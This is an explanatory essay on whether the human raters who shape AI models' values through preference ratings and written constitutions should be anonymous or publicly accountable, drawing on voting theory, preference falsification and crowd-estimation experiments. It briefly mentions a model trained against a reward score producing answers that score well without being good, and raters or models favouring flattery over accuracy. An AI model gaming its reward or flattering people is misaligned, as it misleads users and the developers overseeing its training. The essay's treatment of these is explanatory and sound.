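# Anonymous and Accountable Human Feedback for Training AI Values

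## How human feedback shapes a model's values, and what "anonymous" and "accountable" mean

Developers first train a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing. The resulting model is good at continuing documents but bad at answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a model that received the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", supplied George W. Bush's name, and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar. A further round of training turns the model into an assistant and determines how it behaves where people disagree, including which requests it refuses, how blunt it is with someone in distress, and what it will say about euthanasia. People who talk about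 a model's "values" mostly mean these dispositions.

Human judgement enters that further training in two ways. In preference-based training, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. In constitutional training, people write principles and an AI applies them. Here, "raters" means all the people involved, including paid workers, survey participants and ordinary users, whether they judge answers or rules. Most raters work out of public view. Whether people who shape a model's values should instead give their names and reasons depends partly on how the training works.

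### Preference-based training

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that became standard, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data company. The contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained its model to imitate those answers. Then, for each of some 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine of the model's answers. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and each pair records which of two answers the contractor ranked higher.

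The next step turns those records into numbers. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, r. A formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 links scores to choices:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half. If A leads by one point, the formula predicts that raters will choose it 73% of the time, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula makes the recorded choices as likely as possible. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's choice. The penalty is 0.13 if the reward model scored the chosen answer two points higher than the other and 2.13 if it scored it two points lower, so confident mistakes receive the largest penalties.

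Finally, the assistant writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI did this on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. It added a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because a model trained to raise its score can produce answers that score well without being good. The contractors preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

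Only differences between scores matter in the formula. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a reward model is a proxy fitted to comparisons and does not measure quality on an absolute scale. The formula also gives each answer a single score, which assumes that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) gives this restriction as a reason to look for other methods. A single score also poorly represents a population split into camps, and the fitted score is a compromise that depends on how many raters each camp supplied.

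The training data also leaves out raters' reasons. Lambert describes an early Anthropic interface that let raters add notes on a conversation and mark their preference on an eight-point scale. The researchers still trained the reward model only on which answer the rater preferred.

So a reward model can only be as honest as the choices behind it, and some kinds of dishonesty hurt more than others. Take an invented case in which 60% of raters privately prefer a blunt answer A and 40% prefer a gentler answer B. The formula puts A ahead by 0.41. Now let a quarter of A's supporters choose B because a colleague is watching. A's share falls to 45%, its lead turns into a deficit of 0.20, and training pushes the model towards the answer that most raters liked less. Carelessness is milder. If a fifth of the original group click at random instead, A's share slips to 58% and it keeps a lead of 0.32.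 Random noise shrinks the gap, while pressure in one direction can reverse it, and collecting more ratings under the same pressure does not help. (All this supposes that raters had a preference to begin with, which is open to doubt.)

### Constitutional training

Lambert estimates that a single human comparison costs about a dollar or more in 2026, sometimes above ten, while a judgement by an AI model costs less than a cent. This difference was one motive for the second route. Another was that anyone can read a page of principles, but tens of thousands of ratings are too many to read and summarize.

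Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, introduced the method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wrote a separate set of 16 principles about avoiding harm for each of its two stages. In the first stage, a model answered a provocative prompt, criticised its answer using one of the principles, and rewrote it. For instance, when asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model first recommended an app, then wrote that this would invade the neighbour's privacy, and finally advised against the hacking. The researchers then trained a fresh model on the rewritten answers.

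In the second stage, an AI did the rater's job. It was given a prompt, two answers and one principle drawn at random from the second set, and it picked the better answer. One principle asked for the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices and trained the assistant against it, as in RLHF. The reward model was also trained on 135,296 human comparisons of how helpful answers were, but all 182,831 comparisons about harm came from the AI.

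Those figures show how differently the two routes spread human influence. With 16 principles drawn at random in the second stage, each one governed roughly 11,400 comparisons. A contractor who misjudges a single pair barely changes a score, because colleagues' judgments average out the mistake. There is no such averaging for a person who words a principle badly, or words it to please a boss. Using several principles reduces this problem somewhat, since the researchers found that the reward model behaved more robustly than when a single principle decided every comparison. The people who write the principles don't have full control either, because the AI interprets words like "ethical" based on the text it learned from.

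Bai and colleagues admitted that they had picked their principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and thought a larger set of stakeholders should redo the selection. To involve more people, Anthropic (2023) turned public input into a constitution of 75 principles in its Collective Constitutional AI project, and OpenAI has surveyed members of the public about its own rules. Company staff still led the writing of Anthropic's current constitution. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) describes it as an explanation of the values the company wants and the reasons for them, replacing an earlier list of standalone principles. Claude uses the text to produce training material, including sample conversations and rankings of possible answers. OpenAI's counterpart is its Model Spec. Both "constitution" and "specification" mean a written document that states how a model should behave.

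Neither human nor AI feedback has displaced the other. Lambert reports that leading developers still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human ratings are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI ratings are consistent but biased in ways that can spread through the whole model. The claim about human ratings assumes that raters report what they think.

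### Four choices behind two words

"Anonymous or accountable" sounds like one decision. In practice a developer makes at least four, and can make each of them separately.

Feedback is anonymous when no relevant audience can connect it to a named person. That audience may be the other raters, the developer or the public. A rater can be anonymous to one of these and identifiable to another, so "anonymous" means little unless the audience is specified. Pseudonymous feedback falls between anonymous and named feedback because it carries a lasting identifier, such as a worker number, that is not the person's name.

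Feedback schemes also differ in whether raters must give reasons. This requirement is closely tied to accountability, the expectation that one may have to justify a judgement to someone else. Accountability doesn't require a public name. A contractor known only by a number is accountable to a supervisor who may ask for an explanation. Someone named on a long list that nobody will follow up is identifiable but hardly accountable. People can also give reasons without being identifiable or accountable. When Anthropic's Societal Impacts team invited Claude users to describe what they hoped and feared from AI, nearly 81,000 took part, and they could explain themselves without facing anyone who might object.

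Feedback methods also differ in whether people deliberate before they judge. Deliberation is structured discussion in which people hear information, reasons and opposing views. OpenAI's contractors had a shared chat room where researchers answered their questions about the task, but this was instruction rather than deliberation because the researchers already had the answers.

The last choice is whether the developer can trace and verify the rater. Tracing means linking a judgement to the same person's other judgements. Verifying means checking that exactly one real, eligible person is behind the identifier. Ouyang and colleagues did some of this with the customers who supplied their prompts: they accepted at most 200 prompts per user ID and split the data so that no customer's prompts appeared in both the training and test sets. The same approach works for ratings. If each rater has a stable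 number but no name, a developer can limit one person's weight, notice someone who clicks at random, and remove bad data later.

The table places five common arrangements on these choices. It gives the typical case, and practice varies a good deal within each row.

| Arrangement | Who can see the rater's identity? | Must raters give reasons? | Does discussion come first? | Can the developer trace and verify? |
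|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid annotators with an ID | The data company, sometimes the developer | Usually not; notes may be optional | Rarely, beyond instructions and questions to staff | Yes, through the ID and the data company |
| Users pressing thumbs up or down | The developer, if the account carries a name | No | No | Traces to an account; often cannot verify the person |
| Survey panels | The panel company | Seldom | No | Yes, but through the panel company |
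| Citizens' panels (members of the public, often picked by lot, who hear evidence and make recommendations) | Other members and the organisers, sometimes the public | Yes, in discussion, though a final vote may be secret | Yes | Yes, through the organisers |
| Named authors of a constitution | Everyone | Yes, if the document explains itself | Yes, among authors and reviewers | Yes |

Paid annotators are the clearest example of raters who are anonymous to the public but traceable by the developer. Nobody outside OpenAI and its suppliers can connect a particular InstructGPT ranking with a particular contractor. OpenAI's researchers, however, screened candidates with a test and, according to Coyne (2026) in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, used 75% agreement with their own answers as a soft cutoff. In an early RLHF project, Anthropic did not filter raters by agreement, but it banned a small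 number whose data were very poor and discussed hard cases with the rest in a Slack channel.

These raters were therefore accountable to the developer, which affects what their ratings mean. Coyne separates three jobs a rater might be doing: extending the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for, supplying independent evidence (about what is harmful, say, or what a community finds offensive), and exercising some authority as a representative of the public. Checking raters against the researchers' answers makes sense for the first job but undermines the other two, since a rater who wants to keep the work learns to answer as the researchers would. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure aligned the model mostly to their labelers and researchers, and they did not claim that it represented human values more broadly. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) go further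 in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, arguing that developers tell raters in advance how to interpret good behaviour, then filter out or merge the disagreements that remain.

After 2022, the developers of major models virtually stopped reporting publicly who their annotators were or how they trained them, according to an analysis cited in *Position* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025). A developer could protect individual raters by withholding their names and still publish the make-up of its pool, its instructions and each rater's separate choices. Xu and colleagues ask for something close to this, and point out that the makers of HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, have already released individual ratings after previously giving only averages.

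The people who write an AI's constitution, by contrast, can face public scrutiny. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), published in January, names five people on its title page and marks two of them as lead authors. Both have since answered for it in public. Amanda Askell discussed the document's choices on a podcast from Lawfare, a legal publication. Carlsmith presented the work at Yale Law School and took recorded questions, speaking in a personal capacity (*Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, 2026). Less friendly attention came from the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, which ran *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’* (Sibarium, 2026) under a headline about the ethicists "shaping Claude's conscience". Even here the naming is partial. The author list also includes "several Claude models, and many other contributors", and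 the acknowledgements thank external reviewers without identifying them.

### Three positions and what divides them

Defenders of anonymous feedback argue that raters should judge alone and in private, because people report their real preferences only when nobody can hold those preferences against them. Others want anyone who helps set a model's values to do so publicly and give reasons, because people judge more carefully when they must answer for their judgements, and others can then challenge them. A third group would have raters discuss the question openly and then answer in private, hoping that they will benefit from the discussion without feeling pressure from an audience when they answer.

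Some of this disagreement is about legitimacy, meaning who is entitled to decide how a widely used AI behaves, and no experiment will settle that. Much of it, though, turns on four questions of fact:

- Misreporting: how often do people give a different answer when others can see it, and on which topics? If the shift is small or rare, the main argument for anonymity loses most of its force.
- Conduct: do people behave worse when nobody can identify them? For ratings this covers careless clicking and organised attempts to skew a model, as well as plain malice. It also matters whether a traceable pseudonym is enough to prevent it.
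- Quality of judgement: does having to justify a judgement make it better, or does it mainly teach people to say what their audience wants to hear?
- The effect of discussion: do people come out of a structured discussion better informed, or do they drift towards whatever the majority, or the most confident speaker, already thought? A private vote at the end cannot undo a change of mind that the discussion has already produced.

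## The case for anonymous feedback

The argument for anonymous feedback starts with the secret ballot, which most democracies use. Someone who bribes or threatens voters needs to know how they voted, to check that the bribe worked or to decide whom to punish. If nobody can trace a ballot, voters can take the money or pretend to give in to the threat, then vote as they please. John Stuart Mill argued that a vote is a trust and should be cast in public, but few countries have followed his advice.

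In *Secret Votes and Secret Talk*, Ferejohn (2010) says democracy needs a chain of responsibility connecting the people to their laws. A bought vote connects the laws to the buyer instead. Ratings are open to the same abuse. A government that wanted a popular chatbot to speak well of it could pay raters to favour flattering answers, or threaten raters within its reach. If ratings were public, the government could check who had complied.

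Secrecy works against bribery only when voters cannot opt out of it. Voters who are free to show a marked ballot can sell their vote, and an employer can draw conclusions from a refusal to show it. Rating platforms can't fully match the secrecy of a polling booth, since a rater working at home can photograph the screen. They also tend to let data companies trace ratings to annotators, whereas election officials check a voter's name against a register but can't then tell which ballot is whose. A consistent defender of anonymity should object to that tracing almost as much as to publication, since annotators depend on the company for work.

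### How preference falsification works

The economist Timur Kuran has argued that ordinary concern for reputation is enough to put pressure on people, even when nobody bribes or threatens them. In *Chameleon voters and public choice*, Kuran (1987) modelled a community that votes openly and found that a policy with few private supporters can still win strong public support. Secret voting removes that possibility. Kuran calls the voters' behaviour preference falsification, which means responding to social pressure by publicly stating a preference one does not hold in private.

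Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, used the idea to explain why revolutions take everyone by surprise. A government stands at position 0 and an opposition at position 1. Each person has a private preference, x, somewhere between them, which Kuran defines as the position that person would take in a secret ballot. The person then declares a public preference, y, choosing whichever gives the highest total of

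$$V(y) = R(y) + N(1 - |x - y|)$$

R is the reputational benefit of being known to hold y, including any rewards and punishments from other people. N is the benefit of integrity, which shrinks as the gap between x and y grows, so people with strong convictions lose the most by hiding them.

Kuran deliberately leaves out of the formula whether the person's side wins, since one declaration has almost no effect on who governs. Raters are in much the same position. One comparison among tens of thousands barely changes a reward model, so misreporting has almost no effect on how the finished assistant behaves, while honesty could immediately hurt the rater's standing with colleagues.

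Reputation in turn depends on the size of a person's camp, because members reward each other with company and support, and a bigger camp has more to offer. Each person therefore has a threshold, the level of public opposition at which joining becomes worthwhile. In one of Kuran's examples, nobody openly opposes the government at first. If people come to expect that fewer than 20% will oppose it, support for the opposition falls back to zero. If they expect more than 20%, the most discontented people join the opposition, then slightly less discontented people follow, and so on until everyone has switched. Private preferences are the same in both cases. In another example, a fifth of the population privately wants the opposition's full programme, but nobody says so publicly.

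An observer who sees only public declarations can therefore be badly wrong. In September 1977, 16 months before the Iranian monarchy fell, a CIA study concluded that the Shah's position was very secure. Kuran's explanation is that Iranians had hidden their discontent from the CIA, the opposition and each other. This explanation fits the events well, but Kuran constructed it afterward, and nobody had recorded the private preferences on which it depends. He also assumes that people already have private preferences, whereas some raters may have no settled opinion to falsify.

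The mechanism matters for reward models because misreporting can lead to more misreporting. If a quarter of the people who prefer an answer hide their preference, the remaining three quarters become more exposed, and some of them may start hiding theirs too. If everyone eventually picks the other answer, the Bradley–Terry formula can always fit the data better by widening the gap between the two scores. The scores would then be the same as if everyone agreed, even though people are privately split.

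For this to happen, raters must have some idea of how others are rating and must expect others to learn how they rated. Members of a named public panel meet both conditions. Annotators who work alone on separate screens don't know how their colleagues are rating or expect colleagues to see their ratings, though they may still try to guess what the company wants. Kuran's theory does not include an estimate of how often people misreport in such settings, so surveys and experiments are needed to measure it.

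On this account, discussion alone doesn't solve the problem, because people can be as insincere in a discussion as in a vote. In *Insincere deliberation and democratic failure* (1998), Kuran argued that new forums for citizens will not produce honest discussion unless institutions protect dissenters and political culture rewards candour.

### What raters risk

Some judgements are riskier to make under one's own name than others. The New Republic's *Private Truths, Public Lies*, a review of Kuran's 1995 book of the same name, observes that anyone who speaks frankly about Malcolm X, the Middle East or the regulation of pornography risks their reputation with somebody. Raters deal with similar material when they choose between two replies to a teenager who has lost faith in the family's religion, or decide whether an explicit story goes too far. In countries that criminalise apostasy or homosexuality,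 choosing the more tolerant reply could get an identifiable rater in trouble with the police as well as the neighbours.

The format of preference data adds to the danger. A rater who must choose between two answers about a war may think both are terrible and pick the less misleading one. A published record would show only that a named person preferred an answer that looks indefensible when quoted alone. Letting raters attach reasons would help only if hostile readers read them.

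Raters also can't easily judge the risk in advance. In *Image versus Information*, Ali and Bénabou (2020) stress that social punishment is unpredictable. It can range from mild ostracism to mob action, and people have lost their jobs and families after being publicly shamed online for minor offences. They also note that norms change. Divorce and cohabitation went from stigmatised to broadly accepted, while overt racism and domestic violence went from normal to scorned. A rating that looks harmless now could therefore embarrass the rater in ten years if the record still exists.

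People who foresee all this may decline to take part. The remaining raters would then be disproportionately those with secure jobs, popular opinions or a taste for controversy. Weighting the panel by age, sex and region would not correct this, because the missing people differ from the others in the very opinions the developer wants to learn. Contractors paid by the hour also have much less protection than the people credited with writing Claude's constitution, who have faced hostile press coverage but took on a public role as professionals with an employer's support.

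This part of the case rests on what happens to people in politics and ordinary social life, not on documented reprisals against raters. It also supports less secrecy than it might seem to. The New Republic gives the example of the convention that drafted the United States Constitution, which James Madison closed to the public so that delegates could say what they really thought (Thomas Jefferson deplored the decision). Closing the convention protected the delegates from the public, but they all knew who among them was speaking.

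### Independent errors

Another argument for private judgement applies even if everyone is honest. When many people estimate something, some guess too high and others too low, and averaging cancels much of the error. If the errors are independent and each has variance σ², the error of an average over n people has variance σ²/n, so averaging a hundred estimates reduces the typical error to a tenth of one person's. But if everyone's error has a part in common, averaging doesn't remove that part, however many people the researcher adds.

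Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, use an identity that makes the point precisely:

$$\text{collective error} = \text{average individual error} - \text{diversity}$$

Collective error is the squared distance between the group's average estimate and the truth. Average individual error is the mean of each person's squared distance from the truth, and diversity is the variance of the estimates. If the truth is 10 and two people guess 6 and 16, their individual errors are 16 and 36, averaging 26. Their mean guess is 11, the diversity is 25, and the collective error is 1. If they then see each other's guesses and both settle on 11, each person is closer to the truth, but the collective error is still 1, and outsiders can no longer see the disagreement that would have given them reason to be careful.

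Lorenz and colleagues looked for this pattern in the laboratory. They divided 144 students at ETH Zurich into 12 groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy and the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. Each student sat in an isolated cubicle, answered every question five times, and was paid for each estimate that came close to the truth. For two of the questions, students learned nothing about the others' answers. For two they saw the group's average between rounds, and for the other two they saw all 12 individual estimates.

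When students had information about the others, their estimates converged strongly, but collective error hardly changed. The researchers also scored how central the truth was among each group's sorted estimates, from 0 if it lay outside the whole range to 6 if it lay between the middle two. Information about others lowered this score by about one point, yet it made students more confident. A developer looking at such a group would see 12 people in firm agreement and might well trust them more than they deserved.

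The experiment tested the effect of seeing other people's answers, but not the effect of being identified with one's own, because the researchers promised everyone anonymity. It therefore supports keeping raters from seeing each other's answers, which a developer could do with named raters by withholding all ratings until the last one is in. Anonymous raters who could watch a running tally would still lose their independence. One small hint that being observed matters is that first-round estimates appeared less spread out in the conditions where others would later learn of them. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that students may have felt uneasy about standing out, even without names attached. A minor drawback of anonymity was that it allowed pranks. The researchers discarded four of the 4,320 estimates because students had typed enormous numbers to see what would happen to the average or the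 graph.

A larger experiment soon complicated the advice to keep people apart. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) asked 5,180 people at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires eight general-knowledge questions, including the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, with 20 seconds per question. They then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

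The main comparison used the 280 groups with complete data, or 1,400 people. The average of four group answers had 49.2% less error than the average of all 1,400 initial answers. Individuals' errors also fell by about 31% after discussion. On the four questions that groups had not discussed, averages of the revised answers improved by less than 3%, so a second attempt alone doesn't explain the improvement. In a follow-up with 100 students, participants rated sharing arguments and reasoning together as the biggest contributor to their agreement, at 7.7 out of 10.

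Talking helped in Buenos Aires, when information about others had not helped in Zurich, because people could explain their answers and the groups didn't mix with each other. The Zurich students saw only numbers, so they could follow the crowd but not learn the reasons for anyone's beliefs. In Buenos Aires, members of a group moved closer together, but the groups moved further apart, which left plenty of differences to cancel in the final average. Independence between groups therefore still mattered. After the discussion, averaging people from different groups gave 26% less error than averaging people from the same groups, and one or two group answers were no better than the five or ten separate opinions behind them.

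Other work also suggests that the Zurich result doesn't always hold. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2020), in *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds*, reanalysed four datasets covering 2,885 people and found that the effect of social influence depends on both how concentrated it is in a few people and how the initial estimates are distributed. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2015), in *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy*, found the Zurich result surprising, given earlier evidence that feedback improves accuracy. They describe a procedure in which people fill in private questionnaires, receive each other's estimates or arguments, and answer again. People can therefore exchange reasons without giving their names, so the benefits of exchange are not by themselves an argument for identifying anyone. Navajas and colleagues also kept their data anonymous, although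 members of a group saw and heard each other.

Both experiments used questions with known answers. Researchers could check, for example, whether discussion brought people closer to the true height of the Eiffel Tower. There is no such figure for how willing a chatbot should be to discuss assisted dying, so convergence among raters could mean that they had learned something, or only that the less confident had given way. Navajas and colleagues limit their claim to general-knowledge questions, where correctness is easy to judge and nobody votes strategically. Lorenz and colleagues presume that herding is stronger for opinions, but they didn't test this. They mention an experimental music market in which publishing download counts could turn almost any average song into a hit. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) draws on the Navajas result in a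 setting where human judges choose between two competing statements. This format resembles comparing a model's answers, but the supporting evidence the paper cites still concerns how accurately groups answer factual questions.

For questions of value, "error" needs a different definition, such as the gap between the rating someone gives and the rating they would give in private. The errors are then independent only if these gaps don't all lean the same way. Making ratings public threatens this, because an audience can push everyone in the same direction.

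### Visibility as a motive and as noise

Ali and Bénabou modelled this problem mathematically. A "principal", such as a government or a charity, wants people to contribute to a public good and can choose how visible each contribution is. Visibility motivates people and costs almost nothing. But it also makes their behaviour harder to interpret, and the principal wants to learn from that behaviour how much people value the good, so that it can decide on its own spending or on a law.

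Their model has a version for contested norms, with religion, abortion and minority rights as examples, in which people truly want different things. Person i contributes

$$a_i = v_i + \theta_i + \mu_i\, x\, \xi(x)$$

Here v is the person's general public-spiritedness, θ is how much they value this particular good, and μ is how much they care about their image. The principal sets x, the visibility of individual actions. The last factor, ξ(x), is how much an extra unit of contribution improves a person's expected reputation. If people differ in their concern for image, ξ(x) shrinks as visibility rises, because observers start to suspect that a generous person is showing off. But the total effect of visibility on contributions, x times ξ(x), still grows.

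Averaging over a very large population gives

$$\bar{a} = \bar{v} + \theta + \mu\, x\, \xi(x)$$

where θ and μ are now population averages. The principal sees the average contribution and wants to work out θ. Differences between individuals in their concern for image cancel out. The average concern, μ, does not cancel, and the principal doesn't know it exactly. If its variance is σ<sub>μ</sub>², then an estimate of θ taken from the average contribution has an error with variance

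$$x^2\, \xi(x)^2\, \sigma_\mu^2$$

Doubling the total effect of visibility therefore quadruples this variance. The population in the model is already infinite, so a bigger sample cannot help.

Ali and Bénabou then work out how much visibility the principal should choose. More visibility raises contributions, but it also makes them vary with people's concern for image, which is unrelated to the good's value, so the principal learns less from them. The best level is above zero but below the level the principal would choose if it could find out μ afterwards. Complete privacy is best only in the limit where the importance of image becomes wholly unpredictable. The model therefore supports limiting publicity, but a defender of total anonymity needs a further argument.

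Its best-known implication is that a fast-changing society should generally have more privacy than a static one, a conclusion Ali and Bénabou (2016) reached in an earlier working paper, *Image Versus Information*. A principal who is unsure where average values now stand has more to learn from behaviour, and so loses more when image concerns distort it. In the 2020 version, this conclusion holds without further conditions when people have different values. When they share the same values but have different information, it holds only if their own information is much more precise than their common starting beliefs. Faster change in how much people care about their image has a less certain effect, and over a middle range it can make more visibility worthwhile.

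Unlike a shift in average opinion, a wider spread of opinion around a stable average raises the best level of visibility in the version for contested norms. Each action then reveals less about a person's general character, so a given amount of visibility exerts less pressure and the principal can allow more. For a developer, this would mean that privacy matters most on topics where public opinion is moving, which need not be the ones people argue about most fiercely. Ali and Bénabou use same-sex marriage as one example of a moving norm. However, the Supreme Court opinion they quote links that shift to couples living more openly and to public as well as private dialogue, which anonymous feedback alone would not have supplied.

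The case for anonymity is stronger for ratings than for the contributions in the model, because a rater's care is easier to separate from the rater's choice. A contribution is a single number that reflects both effort and opinion, so the principal can't encourage one without disturbing the other. With ratings, the developer can pay for careful work, and check it through worker numbers, without making anyone's choices public. Ali and Bénabou find that if payments cost the principal nothing beyond the money transferred, it should rely on them entirely and use no publicity. But paying for the "right" answer to a question of value would require the developer to decide the answer first.

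### A worked illustration

A much simpler calculation shows when the information lost to publicity outweighs the extra care. The numbers are invented, and the formula is not Ali and Bénabou's. A developer asks n people to score an answer and uses their average to estimate what the wider population privately thinks of it. The expected squared error of that average is

$$\text{error} = \frac{\text{noise variance}}{n} + \text{bias variance}$$

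Each rater's error combines noise, which is independent of other raters' errors, with bias, which all the raters share. In this example, private raters are a little careless, with a noise standard deviation of 3, but have no shared bias. Public raters take more care, which lowers the noise to 2, but the audience shifts all their scores by the same unknown amount, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The average of n ratings then has an expected squared error of 9/n for private raters and 4/n + 0.09 for public raters.

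| Number of raters | Error with private ratings | Error with public ratings | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.53 | Public |
| 56 | 0.16 | 0.16 | About equal |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.094 | Private |

Publicity helps in a small group because it reduces carelessness, which is the main problem there. In a large group, averaging offsets carelessness even without publicity, while the error in public feedback can never fall below 0.09.

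Which row applies to preference-based training depends on whether we consider a single pair of answers or a general trait. A single pair may have only one rater, so that rater's extra care matters a great deal. But a reward model pools thousands of comparisons, and a general trait such as bluntness with people in distress depends on a large share of them. If an audience makes raters favour gentleness throughout, the bias accumulates in the trait even though it barely shows in any one pair.

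The result also depends on how much more careful publicity makes raters. If it made them no more careful, private ratings would be more accurate at every group size. If it cut the noise to 1, public ratings would be more accurate for groups of up to about 89 raters. The shared push must also be unknown, because a developer who knew its size could subtract it. It must be shared because pushes in a random direction for each rater would average out like any other noise.

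The most generous assumption is that private raters share no bias. People who are recruited through the same website and read the same instructions could easily share a weakness for long or confident answers, even if they rate independently. In the Zurich experiment, before anyone had seen anyone else's estimates, the typical answer (Lorenz and colleagues used the geometric mean) was too low on all six questions, by between 12% and 55%. If the private raters in the illustration shared a bias with a standard deviation of 0.2, it would take 100 of them to match the public raters, and if the standard deviation were 0.3, no number of them would be enough.

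## The case for public, reasoned feedback

Supporters of public feedback argue that someone who helps decide how an institution treats other people owes those people a considered judgement, and should be ready to defend it to them. They object to the premise of the case for anonymity, which is that feedback should measure a rater's private preference and that an audience distorts it.

### A vote as a trust

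John Stuart Mill, who had earlier supported the secret ballot, gave the classic version of this argument in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He starts from the principle that nobody has a moral right to power over other people. Whoever holds such power holds it in trust for them. A vote is a small share of that power, because it helps choose the laws that everyone must obey. Voters must therefore choose what they honestly think best for the public, as jurors must give the verdict they think right, and the public may watch and criticise how they vote.

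Mill argues that if the vote were a right, as some claim, we could not blame anyone for selling it. He accepts secret voting in private clubs because a member voting on a candidate is only saying whether he is willing to keep that person's company, which is his own business, and because secrecy prevents quarrels.

Mill also thought that secrecy wrongly teaches voters that they may vote as they please, because people learn what a duty involves from how society presents it. In his view, many voters have some preferences on private grounds and others on public grounds, but would admit only to the public-spirited ones, so open voting encourages them to act on those. The audience needn't be wise, since merely expecting to explain a choice makes people think before they act and puts them off choices that nobody could defend.

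He accepted that secrecy may be the smaller evil where powerful people can punish voters, as they could in the late Roman republic. But he judged that landlords and employers in England were losing their hold over voters, and that voters' selfishness had become the greater danger. Britain adopted the secret ballot anyway in 1872.

A person can believe that a vote is a trust and still favor the secret ballot. Mill's father, James Mill, held both views, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on publicity. Jeremy Bentham wanted voters to serve the greatest number, but he thought secrecy was generally suitable for elections because publicity can expose a voter to interests opposed to the public's. They disagreed with the younger Mill on a factual question, whether voters are more likely to go wrong when they are watched or when they are not.

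### Why a private vote may not reveal a preference

Brennan and Pettit, in *Unveiling the Vote* (1990), rebuilt the argument on the less flattering assumption that people mostly want money and social acceptance. They describe two ideals of voting. Under the preference ideal, people vote for the outcome they want, all things considered, and the election turns their competing wishes into a compromise. Under the judgement ideal, they vote for what they think best for everyone. Two people with different preferences can both be right about what they want, but if they disagree about the common good, each must think the other mistaken, which gives them something to argue about.

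Brennan and Pettit think the secret ballot often fails to reveal voters' preferences, though its defenders usually assume that it does at least that. Suppose a voter would be $12,000 better off if one candidate won, and has a 1 in 12,000 chance of deciding the election. Voting for that candidate is worth one dollar. If the voter's friends admire concern for the poor, being able to tell them truthfully about voting for the other candidate could easily be worth more. Other votes express anger, class loyalty or a wish to be on the winning side. Such motives can outweigh a preference about the outcome even in a closed booth.

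Kuran also started from the fact that one person's choice has little effect on the result, and concluded that public declarations are unreliable. Brennan and Pettit conclude that since something other than the outcome will drive the vote anyway, institutions should make good use of the desire for approval. If friends and colleagues may find out how someone voted and ask why, that person needs a choice that is "discursively defensible", meaning that the reasons for it would carry weight with the listeners too. For example, "It suits me" would not answer someone who says that the policy will harm the country. The surest way to have a good answer is to vote for what one really thinks best.

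This last step requires a varied audience. A voter whose friends all agree can win their approval by copying them. Brennan and Pettit reply that people in pluralistic societies move between circles with different views, so tailoring a vote to one circle is risky and others tend to notice. They make an exception for closed, homogeneous communities. They also propose only a mild form of open voting, in which supporters of different candidates might walk to different booths in view of bystanders, but nobody would keep a record. Voters could not opt out, because if they could, the lazy and the timid would do so, and it would still be rude to ask how anyone had voted.

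### Reasons that others can accept

Nobody asks shoppers to justify their purchases in this way. Elster (1986) explains in *The Market and the Forum* that a consumer's options differ only in how they affect the consumer, whereas a citizen's choices also affect other people, who may object if the citizen's preferences are spiteful. Preferences can also be defective in a less obvious way. People sometimes stop wanting what they think they cannot have, like the fox in the fable who decided that the grapes were sour, so a count of their preferences understates what they have lost.

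Elster describes how public argument might improve preferences. A speaker can't persuade an audience to adopt a policy by saying that it benefits the speaker, and so must offer a reason that appeals to others. At first this may be lip service. Over time, the theory goes, people come to believe the reasons they keep giving, an effect Elster later called "the civilizing force of hypocrisy". He was broadly sympathetic to the theory but raised seven objections. One is that people can sincerely persuade themselves that whatever benefits them is the only way to serve the common good.

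Goodin (1995), in *Laundering preferences*, first published in 1986, points out that judging outcomes only by how well they satisfy preferences does not distinguish feeding a starving person from indulging a sadist. The usual solution is to give people rights that protect them from other people's nasty preferences. Goodin would first try to clean up the preferences themselves, which he thinks is possible because a preference is more than a place in a ranking. On his account, people have a latent moral sense, and having to argue in public reminds them of principles they already hold.

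A reward model is trained only on raters' choices, so it cannot distinguish a rater who chose an answer for its flattery from one who chose it for its accuracy. Unless the developer also collects raters' reasons and uses them, any filtering out of bad reasons, such as a liking for flattery, has to happen before the rater chooses.

### From voters to raters

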